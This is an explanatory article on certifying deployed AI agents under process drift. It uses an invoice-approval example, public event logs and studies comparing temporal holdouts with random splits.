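# Temporal Holdouts and Process Drift in Certifying Deployed AI Agents

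## What a certificate for an AI agent claims

A deployed agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps in an organization's real work, such as approving invoices or answering customers. Before deploying an agent, an organization usually runs it on records of past work, compares its actions with the correct ones, and approves it if the two agree often enough. But organizations keep changing the steps, rules, data or people involved in their processes, which is called process drift. After enough drift, a good result on last year's records is weak evidence of how the agent will perform next month. A temporal holdout partly addresses this problem. Testers set aside the most recent records and keep them unseen until the final test, to see how an agent built on older work handles newer work.

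Financial firms already use agents of this kind. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents, and that each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans. They argue that an assessor should examine the deployment rather than the product on sale, because the same product poses different risks with read-only access to a sealed-off test environment than with live credentials. They define a deployment as including the model and its version, the harness (the software that runs the model step by step and holds its policy settings), the tools and credentials, the operating environment, an accountable owner, and when that configuration was in force.

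### The claim and who makes it

A certificate is a recorded claim, by the deployer or an outside assessor, that a given agent meets stated criteria under stated conditions. A complete claim names a configuration, a set of tasks, a level of performance and a period. For example, a certificate might claim that an agent with a specified model, instructions and permissions chooses the correct action on at least 97% of a company's domestic invoices from January to June. The agent's operating boundary is the set of tasks, permissions, tools and conditions that the claim covers. The period is the certificate's validity window, after which the certificate lapses even if nobody has noticed a change.

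Certification usually has a narrower meaning than it does here. The *conformity assessment* page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, as quoted in the glossary entry *Attestation* of the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, distinguishes a first party's "declaration" from a third party's "certification" and notes that neither is by itself a legal guarantee. Here "certificate" covers both, including the internal approval that a risk committee signs. Independence affects whether a reader should believe the result, since a company has reasons to grade its own agent leniently, but it does not make the evidence more recent. An outside auditor who tests an agent on last year's invoices has as much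 difficulty predicting how it will handle next year's as the company's own staff.

Third parties already certify AI agents. In March 2026 the automation software company UiPath (2026) announced that its agents had met AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, after third-party evaluators ran its products through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The auditing firm Schellman conducted the certification, which includes further evaluations every quarter. The announcement names the products but gives no model versions or pass rate. A customer who has only the announcement can learn roughly which tasks were tested and how often the agents will be retested, but not which configuration passed or how well it did.

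### Event logs and cases

The usual evidence about past work is an event log, a time-stamped record of the steps taken in each piece of work. A case is one piece of work followed from start to finish. Sato, de Freitas and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining*, give the minimum that an analyst needs for each event: an identifier for the case, the name of the activity, and a time. Most logs hold more. Five invented rows from an invoice process might look like this:

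| Case | Activity | Time | User | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-0412 | Record Invoice Receipt | 3 March, 09:14 | batch_02 | €2,400 |
| INV-0413 | Record Invoice Receipt | 3 March, 09:15 | batch_02 | €7,000 |
| INV-0412 | Record Goods Receipt | 4 March, 11:02 | user_118 | €2,400 |
| INV-0412 | Remove Payment Block | 4 March, 16:30 | user_031 | €2,400 |
| INV-0412 | Clear Invoice | 11 March, 02:00 | batch_05 | €2,400 |

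Four of the rows belong to invoice 0412. It arrived before the goods, so the system blocked payment. A warehouse worker recorded the delivery the next day, a clerk lifted the block, and an automated program cleared the invoice a week later. Invoice 0413 is a separate case, still open when the extract ends.

The activity names come from a real log, *BPI Challenge 2019*, which a multinational paint and coatings company operating from the Netherlands released in anonymized form. The log covers purchases by some of the company's 60 subsidiaries and contains 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events. The events span 42 activities, performed by 607 people and 20 automated users. Each case is one line of a purchase order and can include several invoices. For example, a year's rent may be a single case with twelve invoices, and one line for logistics services may have hundreds of delivery records.

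The meaning of "97% correct" therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a case. The average case in this log has 6.34 events and the longest has 990, according to *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), a study of agent reliability built on the log. An agent that gets 99% of single steps right, with independent errors, would finish only about 94% of six-step cases without a mistake. If a certificate gives a percentage without its unit, readers can't tell whether it refers to steps or whole cases.

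### The invoice agent

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and has kept twelve months of history, or 12,000 cases. It wants an agent to decide, for each invoice that matches its order and delivery, whether to release the payment or hand the decision to a manager. Handing a decision to a person is called escalation. During the first ten months, clerks could release matching invoices of up to €10,000 on their own authority. At the start of month 11, the finance department lowers the limit to €5,000. In a typical month, 100 of the 1,000 invoices fall between the two limits. The history holds 10,000 cases under the old rule and 2,000 under the new one. The company wants to sign a certificate at the end of month 12 and put the agent to work in month 13. For simplicity, suppose the clerks always followed the rule in force, so the log shows the correct action for every invoice.

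To test the agent, the company divides its history into a training set and a test set. Engineers may use the training set while they build the agent. With a conventional statistical model, they fit its parameters to these cases. With a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, they may instead draw on the cases for the worked examples and instructions they give it. They then measure the result on the test set. A holdout is a test set that nobody uses until the final test. This restriction matters because engineers who check every revision against the same cases tend to keep the revisions that happen to suit those cases, which raises the score without making the agent any better at handling invoices.

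The company could pick the test cases at random (a random split) or cut the history at a date (a time-ordered split). In a time-ordered split, the later part is the temporal holdout. Pal and Bhattacharya split the paint company's log by completion date, using the earliest 201,387 cases for training and the last 50,347 for testing. The choice matters a lot for the invoice agent because only the last two months contain the new rule.

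### Concept drift

Statisticians describe a changing process with probabilities. Let X stand for everything the agent can see about an invoice when it has to act, such as the supplier, the amount and the delivery record, and let Y stand for the correct action. P_t(X, Y) is then the probability, in month t, that an invoice has the features X and calls for the action Y. Concept drift is a change in this joint distribution over time: Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it as the existence of a time t at which P_t(X, Y) differs from P_{t+1}(X, Y). The joint distribution is a product of two factors:

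P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) P_t(Y | X)

P_t(X) describes which invoices arrive and how often. P_t(Y | X) describes which action is correct for an invoice with given features. Either factor can change alone, or both can change together.

Suppose the company buys a smaller firm with many foreign suppliers, and the share of invoices in foreign currency rises from 5% to 25%. The correct treatment of any particular invoice stays the same, so only P_t(X) has changed. The new approval limit instead changes the correct treatment of some invoices, while the same invoices keep arriving. For a matching invoice of €7,000, the probability that escalation is correct goes from 0 to 1 overnight.

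*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing environments, gives "virtual drift" as the usual term for a change in P_t(X) and "real drift" for a change in P_t(Y | X), and notes that some writers use "concept drift" only for the real kind. Lu and colleagues use it for both, which is more useful for certification because virtual drift can also lower a score considerably. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of euro invoices and 80% of foreign-currency ones. When the foreign share rises from 5% to 25%, its overall accuracy falls from about 98% to about 94%, below the 97% in the certificate, although no rule has changed and the agent handles each kind of invoice as well as before. The change in the approval limit has a larger effect. An agent that kept to the old limit would get all 100 of the invoices between €5,000 and €10,000 wrong every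 month, so its accuracy would be 90% even if it made no other mistakes.

Which factor changes depends partly on what X includes. If the agent reads the current approval policy each time it handles an invoice, X includes the approval limit. When the finance department changes the limit, the agent receives an unfamiliar input, but the correct action for a given invoice and limit stays the same. Such an agent might follow the new rule from the day it takes effect, but a test on months 1 to 10 could not confirm this, because every case in those months has the same limit.

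Process drift and concept drift overlap but are not the same. If the company moves its approvals from one office to another and keeps the rule, the process has drifted, but the agent may see the same invoices with the same correct answers. Sato and colleagues found that most methods for analyzing event logs assume that every case follows the same version of the process. In the approval-limit example, an analyst who makes that assumption and pools the twelve months will describe a process that the company never ran.

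### Process, agent and measurement

Suppose that in month 15 a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's decisions and finds 92% correct, below the 97% stated in the certificate. The process may have changed, through a new rule or a different mix of suppliers. The agent may have changed, because an engineer edited its instructions or the vendor changed the underlying model. Or the measurement may have changed, because a new reviewer counts needless escalations as errors and the previous one did not. The remedy is to revise the agent if a rule changed, restore the earlier version if an update made it worse, or recheck the old scores if the new reviewer is stricter.

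The agent, the candidates and the reviewers all changed during a deployment that Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed from March to August 2026. The agent conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1, and reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews in 14 batches. During those months the firm released three sets of changes to the agent. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. A second regular reviewer joined in late May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw scores showed almost no trend, 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who did the scoring, scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month, a clear improvement that the stricter reviewer had hidden. The adjustment removes only differences between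 reviewers. Because the recordings carry no information about the candidate or the job, Zhang and Esposito cannot fully separate an improvement in the agent from a change in the people it interviewed.

Proposals for agent certificates deal most directly with changes to the agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a digital signature that would bind each certificate to one version each of the agent's code, the model and the company's ontology (a formal description of its business concepts). A change to any of these would void the certificate, and no other agent could use it. The paper's pilot study did not test these design requirements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third party issue certificates that each cover a technical specification and an operating environment. If a change to either made renewal necessary, the developer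 would have to repeat the whole procedure.

This kind of binding works only for changes that someone can see. Zhang and Esposito point out that a vendor can update the model it serves under a fixed name, and they could not rule out silent updates in their own data. A similar gap exists for changes to the process. When the finance department lowers the approval limit, the agent's code and model stay the same. Unless somebody also enters the new limit in the ontology, the certificate's signature stays valid while the agent releases 100 payments a month that should have gone to a manager.

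### Past tests and future work

A larger test does not close this gap. If the agent is right on 97% of 2,000 test invoices, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 96.3% to 97.7%. This interval accounts for chance in which invoices were sampled, assuming that future invoices come from the same distribution and that the agent and the scoring don't change. Testing four times as many invoices would halve the interval's width, but neither interval accounts for a new approval limit, which in this example can lower accuracy by ten percentage points in a day.

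The company measures its agent on work from months 1 to 12 and relies on the certificate from month 13 onward. This requires an assumption about how much will change in between, which no score from the first twelve months can establish. Hsu and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their scheme. Their sample claims, for a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, expire after one month or on any material change. AIUC-1 uses quarterly evaluations. Both intervals look like conventions. How long a test result stays informative depends on how fast the process, the agent and the scoring change in a particular company, which the company can learn only by measuring it.

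## How organizational processes change

How long a test result stays useful depends partly on what changes in the process and how quickly. In *Dealing With Concept Drifts in Process Mining*, Bose, van der Aalst and colleagues distinguish changes in control flow (which steps happen, and in what order), data, and resources (the people and systems that do the work). Sato and colleagues add time, which covers how long steps take and how often they occur. Any of these can change without the others, so an analyst who tracks only the order of the steps may call a process stable just after its rules or staff have changed.

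### What can change

A change in the order of steps is the easiest kind to see in an event log. In an example from Bose and colleagues, an organization that used to collect a fee after accepting an application starts to demand it before looking at the application, so the payment event comes before the processing events in every new case. An organization can also add a step, drop one, or start running two steps in parallel.

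The data in a process can change while its steps stay the same. For example, an insurer may stop asking for a certain document, or a company may start recording a supplier's tax number. Such a change can matter more to an agent than a new step, because the agent may rely on a field that clerks no longer fill in.

When a company moves a decision to another department, the activity names in the log usually stay the same and only the user column changes. If the company hands a manual check to a program, the check may also take seconds instead of hours. Staff have habits that no procedure prescribes. Bose and colleagues give the example of someone who always does a set of parallel tasks in the same order. Such a habit can disappear from the log when that person changes jobs.

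### Decision drift

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023), in *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, use the term decision drift for changes in the decisions that determine which path a case takes through a process. A decision consists of a decision point, where a case can continue in more than one way, and a decision rule, which selects the way based on the case's data. Either part can change. In their invented example, a bank gives loan applications of up to 80,000 a normal check and larger ones an extensive check. After a change in regulation, the threshold falls to 50,000, so an application for 60,000 now needs the extensive check.

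This has the same form as the new approval limit for the invoice agent. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma also simulate changes that would take more work to accommodate. In one, the bank keeps the 80,000 threshold but reserves the normal check for applicants with an income above 3,000. In another, it adds a third, simple check for loans of up to 30,000. Engineers could handle the lower threshold by editing one number in an agent's instructions, but they would have to give the agent a new piece of data for the income rule and a new action for the simple check. The new action would also widen the agent's operating boundary.

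Decision drift is easy to miss because a diagram of the process looks the same before and after. Bose and colleagues describe an insurer that raises the limit between low and high claims, so a €1,000 claim that counted as high last year counts as low this year. The share of cases on each route in the log changes, but it can also change for other reasons. In the invoice example, the new limit sends 100 more invoices a month to managers, but the old limit would do the same if the company received 100 more invoices above €10,000 each month. To tell the two causes apart, an analyst has to compare invoices of similar amounts before and after the change.

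### Four patterns over time

Researchers usually sort drift into four patterns: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. *Gradual drift detection in process models using conformance metrics* (Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama, 2022) illustrates them with twelve successive cases of a process whose original steps are A, B, C and D. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2019) suggests how each might arise in the handling of Italian traffic fines. The table combines both sets of examples.

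| Pattern | Twelve successive cases | Hypothetical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | ABCD six times, then ABDC six times | A law abolishes second appeals |
| Gradual | ABCD three times, ABDC, ABCD twice, ABDC twice, ABCD, ABDC three times | Officials become less lenient with drivers slightly over the limit |
| Incremental | ABCD, ABDC, ABDCE and ADCE, three times each | The authority installs payment terminals at toll stations in stages |
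| Recurring | ABCD four times, ABDC four times, ABCD four times | From June to August, police stop drivers and collect fines on the spot |

After a sudden drift, a single date divides the log. A gradual drift has no such date. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces*, describe an interval during which the old behavior fades out and the new one fades in. An insurer might first apply a new check to small claims, for example, and extend it to larger ones over several months. Researchers who simulate such a change often let the share of cases under the old version fall exponentially, as Sato and colleagues explain:

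P(old version at time t) = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the change began and λ sets its speed. If λ is 0.1 per day, about half of the cases still follow the old version after a week and 5% after a month. If an analyst splits the log at a date during the change, both parts will contain both versions.

Incremental drift also takes time, but the process passes through intermediate versions. In the table, the sequence ABDCE belongs to neither the original process nor the final one. An agent that passes a test during that stage has shown it can handle a process that will soon be replaced.

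Recurring drift is hard to recognize in a short log. The company in the invoice example has twelve months of history and therefore only one December. If its clerks handled invoices differently that month, an analyst can't tell from the log whether they do so every year.

Sato and colleagues also distinguish permanent changes from momentary ones, which affect only a few cases. Analysts usually filter out momentary changes as outliers, which makes sense when they want a clean description of the process. But an agent running during a three-day system failure still has to handle the invoices that arrive.

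The patterns can also overlap. A company may change its process every four weeks and have a weekly rhythm within each period. An analyst who compares months will see the four-week changes, while one who compares days may mostly see the weekly rhythm.

### Open cases under old rules

Even when a company changes a rule on a fixed date, the event log may show gradual drift. Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues point out that cases already in progress can continue under the old version while new cases follow the new one. In sudden drift, as Sato and colleagues define it, the new version also takes over open cases, so one case can contain events from both versions. The transition arrangements determine which of these happens, but most event logs don't record them.

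Suppose the company in the invoice example takes half a month on average to decide on an invoice, with some decisions taking a few days and others more than a month. With 1,000 invoices arriving each month, about 500 are open on the day the approval limit drops, and about 50 of these are between €5,000 and €10,000. If the new limit applies to every decision from that day on, clerks escalate all 50. If it applies only to invoices received from that day on, they release the 50 under the old rule, some of them weeks later. During those weeks, a clerk might correctly release one €7,000 invoice and escalate another on the same day, because the second arrived after the change.

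An agent that sees the amount but not the date of receipt can't get both right. An evaluator who assumes the new limit applied to every decision from the first day would also mark the 50 releases as errors. To avoid this, the company has to record which version of the rule governs each case, because the completion date alone doesn't determine it.

### Causes

Some causes come from outside the organization. Bose and colleagues name two laws that forced organizations to change their processes, the Dutch WABO act on building and environmental permits and the American Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting. A law normally takes effect on a set date, so companies can prepare for it. They had much less warning of the Covid-19 pandemic. Adams, van Zelst and colleagues (2021) mention the pandemic in *A Framework for Explainable Concept Drift Detection in Process Mining* as a reason many companies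 had to add digital alternatives to work they used to do in person.

A software release can change the process, the record of it, or both. If a new version of the invoicing system splits "Record Invoice Receipt" into two events, the log changes abruptly even though the clerks do the same work. A release may also change the screens and tools an agent uses, which can break the agent even if the process stays the same.

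Staffing and demand often change together. According to Bose and colleagues, government bodies and insurers check a smaller fraction of cases when too much work piles up, and some organizations skip checks in the weeks before Christmas. This is a problem for anyone who treats the log as a record of correct decisions, because a payment that a clerk released unchecked in December looks like any other released payment. An agent built on such cases may learn to skip the check at other times of year too.

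People inside the organization also change the process on their own. *CONDA-PM*, a review of research on process drift (Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and colleagues, 2020), includes changes that individuals make to cope with their workload and changes that spread informally among colleagues. Suppose clerks tire of lifting payment blocks on invoices that arrive before the goods, and persuade the warehouse to record deliveries a day early. The blocks disappear and the log looks tidier. But a recorded delivery no longer proves that the goods have arrived, so the correct action for an invoice with a recorded delivery may have changed.

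People outside the organization may adapt to its controls, and fraudsters have a strong reason to do so. Once the approval limit falls to €5,000, a dishonest supplier can split a false invoice for €8,000 into two for €4,000 to avoid needing the manager's approval. In the notation of the previous section, P_t(X) changes because more invoices arrive just under the limit. P_t(Y | X) also changes because a €4,000 invoice from a new supplier is now more likely to need further checking. The company's list of rule changes will show the lower limit but not these two effects of it.

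Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues write that changes usually arise without warning and that organizations may overlook them, though they give no count to support "usually". The examples still show why a company can't rely entirely on its own announcements to learn when its process has changed.

### Drift that nobody decided on

Organization researchers use the term "routine" for a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out together. Routines can change through many small variations without anyone intending a redesign. *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes* (Pentland, Liu and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of change. It represented a process as a network in which each point can stand for an action and each connection for one action following another. The simulation added and removed connections a few at a time, as might happen when workers find a shortcut or stop using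 an old one.

Although the changes stayed small, the network could reach self-organized criticality, a term from physics for a state that a system reaches without outside control and in which a small disturbance can set off a large one. The usual example is a growing sandpile, where most added grains do little but an occasional one starts an avalanche. Near this state, a further small change could cause a burst in the complexity of the simulated process and markedly alter its structure.

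A simple count, separate from their model, helps explain how complexity can grow so quickly. A process with one fixed sequence has a single path that a case can take. If workers may skip one step, it has two. With five steps that they can skip independently, it has 32, and with ten it has 1,024. Each new shortcut doubles the number of paths, even though it looks minor to the person who introduces it.

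The simulation also predicts that systems with adaptive programming are prone to these large shifts, while those with deterministic programming are not. If that is right, replacing a fixed program with an agent that varies its actions could make a process less stable. But the result comes from a simulated network, and Pentland, Liu and colleagues offer it as propositions for others to test in real organizations. It gives a reason to expect occasional large changes without a large cause, but a company can't use it to estimate how often they will happen.

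### Changes found in real logs

Of the public logs discussed here, the one on farm subsidies shows the clearest match between a change and its cause. Pauwels and Calders (2018), in *Detecting and Explaining Drifts in Yearly Grant Applications*, studied 43,809 applications by German farmers for direct payments from the European Union between 2015 and 2017, comprising 2,514,266 events. They built a statistical model from the first 30,000 events and scored every application by how probable its events were under the model. Although they had removed the year field so that it could not directly reveal the change, the scores still shifted at around applications 14,000 and 29,000, which matched the beginning of each new year.

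Pauwels and Calders then broke the scores down by field. In the second year, the authority had introduced a new type of document, and the parts of the process that handled it had changed. The recorded land area also looked different, but this may have come from how Pauwels and Calders grouped areas into ranges. Between the second and third years, the main difference was in how the authority used the parts of the process. Pauwels and Calders already knew that regulations changed the process every year, so regulation is a credible explanation for the breaks, although they did not trace either one to a particular regulation.

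The evidence is less certain for loan applications at a financial institution, recorded in a log released for a 2017 analysis competition. Adams and colleagues found that staff workload rose in week 22 and that the time needed to validate an application fell in week 28. They applied a Granger causality test, which checks whether earlier values of one series help predict later values of another, and concluded that the heavier workload had led to faster validation. A competition entrant had also noticed both changes and suggested that staff sped up to cope.

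The explanation is plausible, but the log can't rule out extra training or new staff. The Granger test is weak evidence of a cause because it also linked workload to three other time measures that had not changed around week 28. Adams and colleagues dropped these.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma concluded from the loan offers in the same competition data that the decision rules had probably not changed. Their software still revised its estimate of the rules 19 times, which they attributed to insufficient data. So the institution may have started working faster while its rules stayed the same, and a company that treated every revision as a rule change would have counted 19 changes that probably never happened.

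An Italian software company's help desk shows a large change with no known cause. Its log has 4,579 tickets over four years. Lu, Chen and Poon (2021), in *Detecting and Understanding Branching Frequency Changes in Process Models*, examined what staff did after taking charge of a ticket and found two dates on which the proportions shifted:

| Period | Wait | Require an upgrade | Resolve directly |
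|---|---|---|---|
| Before 31 August 2012 | 21.6% | 0.2% | 78.2% |
| 31 August 2012 to 29 April 2013 | about 45% | 9.6% | about 45% |
| After 29 April 2013 | 64.3% | about 10% | 25.5% |

Before September 2012, staff required an upgrade in about 0.2% of these decisions. Within a year, the rate was about 10%. An agent built on the older tickets would have had few examples of required upgrades, and testing it on those tickets would have shown almost nothing about how it handled them.

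The dates of these changes are uncertain. An earlier analysis by other researchers put the first change at 11 September 2012, and Lu, Chen and Poon acknowledge that they do not know exactly which changes took place. They found two sudden changes, but Yeshchenko and colleagues, who examined the same log with a different method, described the use of the waiting step as drifting gradually until June 2012 and incrementally after that. Whether a change is labelled sudden or gradual therefore depends on the method as well as the process.

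By contrast, *Visual Drift Detection for Event Sequence Data of Business Processes* (Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio et al., 2020) found hardly any strong change overall in 1,050 cases of hospital treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, over 16 months. It did find a repeating pattern in two of the activities that end a hospital stay, labeled Release C and Release D in the anonymized log, and attributed the pattern to seasonal factors.

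The "seasonal" pattern repeated after six or seven steps of 25 cases each, or 150 to 175 cases. At the log's average rate of about 66 cases a month, that is roughly two and a half months, so "seasonal" does not mean yearly here. The log's 16 months would also be too short to confirm a yearly cycle.

The same paper contains a more striking example, in which a new guideline merges two triage steps into one from 4 February 2014. It is best treated as an illustration, because the 2019 paper by the same team gives a similar example about the Italian traffic fines, in which a new law ends second appeals from 4 February 2011. Each example uses four cases, which fall on the same four days of the year: 10 and 15 January, and 4 and 6 February.

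De Leoni and Mannhardt (2015) published the fines log, *Road Traffic Fine Management Process*, which holds 150,370 real cases that run from the issue of a fine to payment, appeal or debt collection. But Yeshchenko and colleagues did not include it in their evaluation. They first write that a new law "could" abolish the second appeal, then describe the four cases as a sudden drift caused by such a law, without naming it. Four cases and an unnamed law are not enough to establish that a real law changed the process, and the evidence that a real guideline changed the hospital process is also insufficient.

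### How often processes change

Bose and colleagues, who had analyzed processes in more than 100 organizations, called it very unrealistic to assume that a process stays the same. However, they do not report how many of the processes changed, or how often. Organizations that ask for such an analysis may also be the ones whose processes are giving them trouble. Pentland, Vaast and Ryan Wolf (2020), in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, noted that little research had both measured and theorized about how processes change.

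Public logs can't fill this gap yet. The farm-payment log has two breaks in three years, the help-desk log has two or three in four years depending on the method, and the sepsis log has no strong break in 16 months. These organizations are not a random sample, and most of the logs come without a list of true changes. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma searched public collections for a log with known decision drifts, but they settled for the loan log, which had none, and had to simulate the changes they wanted to study.

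Even a perfect count from one log would leave the rate very uncertain. If the help desk had exactly two changes in four years, and changes occur independently at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.06 changes a year (one every sixteen years) to 1.8. A validity window based on the lower rate would be too long to be useful if the higher one were true.

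A company can learn more about its own process by keeping a change log, a dated record of each modification. Bose and colleagues observed that very few information systems provided one. For the invoice agent, the log would list new approval limits, software releases and reorganizations, along with the rule for handling cases open at the time of each change. It would not show the early delivery records and the split invoices, which the company could find only by looking at the cases.

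## Random and time-ordered splits compared

The invoice agent can score very differently on a random split and a time-ordered split of the same twelve months of data, and sometimes the lower score is the misleading one.

### What each split estimates

Write a_t(f) for the share of month t's invoices that agent f handles correctly. The company wants to know a_13(f_12), the accuracy in month 13 of an agent built on months 1 to 12. If every month brings the same number of invoices, the score from a random split estimates

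[a_1(f) + a_2(f) + … + a_12(f)] / 12

for an agent f built on a sample of all twelve months. This is average performance over a period the engineers have already sampled. If the company instead cuts the history after month c, the score estimates the average accuracy in months c + 1 to 12 of an agent f_c, which the engineers built without seeing any of those months.

Neither quantity equals a_13(f_12). The random split tests an agent close to the one the company will deploy, since it was trained on data from the whole year, but the test months have rules that already appeared in its training data. The time-ordered split tests an agent on months later than its training data, as in deployment, but that agent was trained on less data, and older data, than the one the company will deploy.

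How far a score misses depends on what happened near the cut. The lower approval limit affects only a tenth of the invoices, so suppose, to make the effect easier to see, that the finance department made a more sweeping change at the start of month 11. The agent is right on 95% of cases under rules it has seen and on 60% under a rule it has not, and one month of cases is enough for it to learn a new rule. Three reasonable tests then give these results:

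| Test | Training cases | Test cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80% of all cases | The other 20% | 95% |
| Cut after month 10 | Months 1–10 | Months 11–12 | 60% |
| Cut after month 11 | Months 1–11 | Month 12 | 95% |

The random split puts about 1,600 of the 2,000 cases under the new rule into the training set, so every rule in the test set also appears in the training set. A cut after month 10 puts all 2,000 into the test set. With a cut after month 11, the engineers can work with 1,000 of them, and the score returns to 95%.

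Now suppose that finance introduces yet another rule in month 13 with probability 0.1. Expected accuracy in that month is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

None of the three tests produces the 91.5% figure, and the company won't observe it either, because the result for month 13 will be near 95% or near 60%.

The tests supply the two accuracies in the formula, but the probability of a change has to come from the history of past changes. For the help desk in the previous section, the range of 0.06 to 1.8 changes a year corresponds to monthly probabilities of about 0.5% to 14%, which would put expected accuracy between 94.8% and 90.1%. Expected accuracy also falls the longer the agent runs. If the monthly probability is 10% and nobody updates the agent after a change, its expected accuracy in month 18 is 60% + 35% × 0.9⁶, or about 79%.

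### How much random splits flatter

To isolate the effect of training dates, an experiment has to hold the test cases and the amount of training data fixed. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, did this with 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 6.5% of the comments. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the last eight months and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. No test comment appeared in either training set.

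The classifier with overlapping training data had an F1 score of 0.632, and the one trained only on earlier data had a score of 0.590. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had rejected) with recall (the share of rejected comments that the classifier flagged), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The gap grew from 0.038 in November 2019 to 0.117 in March 2020, when readers began to write about the pandemic. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April, but it was not in the training data of the classifier that used only earlier comments. The other classifier's score also fell, from 0.693 in November to 0.572 in June, even though about a third of its training data came from the test months. Justen and colleagues suggest that the old comments in its training set reduced its performance. The later comments may also have been harder to classify.

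In online advertising, the same comparison gave a different result when the training period moved one day later. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested three models that predict ad clicks, using 40.4 million ad displays from ten days in October 2014. Liu trained one set of models on data from 21 to 25 October and tested it on the following days, then trained another on data from 22 to 26 October. Liu trained a third set on a random sample from all ten days and tested it on other displays from those days.

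Liu reported AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked display above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual click rates among displays with similar predictions. An invoice agent would need good calibration if, for example, it escalated every case in which it was less than 90% sure.

| Measure | Model | Random split | 26 October, first start date | 27 October, second start date |
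|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 |
| AUC | DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 |
| AUC | DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 |
| Calibration error | Logistic regression | 0.0051 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| Calibration error | DeepFM | 0.0038 | 0.0069 | 0.0040 |
| Calibration error | DCN-v2 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | 0.0044 |

At the first start date, the random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 for all three models. At the second, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. Training size may explain part of this contrast, because the random split had 20% more training data than the time-ordered split at the first start date but only 1% more at the second. Three and four days after the second training period ended, the random split again overstated AUC, by 0.009 to 0.019.

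For logistic regression, the random split understated calibration error by nearly half at both start dates, and at the first date it did so in all three training runs. For two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, the result varied from run to run. A company could therefore get the right accuracy from a random split but still misjudge how far to trust the model's stated confidence.

Calibration did not worsen steadily with distance from the training period, although Liu had expected it to. For logistic regression at the first start date, the average error on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057, which was lowest on the last day. With ten days of data and two training periods that share four days, Liu could not separate the effect of distance from that of the particular day. These results provide no basis for a correction factor for random splits, such as subtracting a fixed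 amount for each day or month of delay.

### The malware experiments

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from computer security. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Researchers had usually evaluated such detectors with random splits or ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. With cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

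Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family into the training set, so the detector is tested on programs similar to those it was trained on. After deployment it also encounters new families. Invoices have a milder version of this problem. Twelve monthly rent invoices from one landlord are nearly identical, and a random split will put some in both the training and test sets. An agent that has learned to handle that landlord will score well on the test invoices. That score is a fair estimate of next month's performance if the suppliers stay the same, but it is too high if they are new.

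The drop in Pendlebury and colleagues' scores is an upper estimate of the effect of dates alone. Cross-validation gave the detectors training data from three years instead of one, and the time-ordered test ran for two years without updating them. Attackers also change their programs to escape detection. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on network attacks, describes drift in that field as permanent and partly adversarial. Apart from fraudsters, few people have a reason to make an invoice agent fail, so a company shouldn't expect a drop this large in its own process.

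Pendlebury and colleagues required that the cases be in date order, that the malware and harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates, and that the test set contain a realistic share of malware. The last requirement made as much difference as the first. When they raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and test sets, the time-ordered scores rose from 0.58 and 0.32 to 0.94 and 0.96. A temporal holdout can mislead in the same way if, for example, it contains only the invoices that clerks settled quickly.

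Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, later found that detector scores can still differ between datasets that meet all three requirements. They compared two such malware collections covering the same years, 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored higher on one collection than on the other. The collections differed in which date was used for each app, how many antivirus programs had to flag an app as malware, and which app markets the apps came from.

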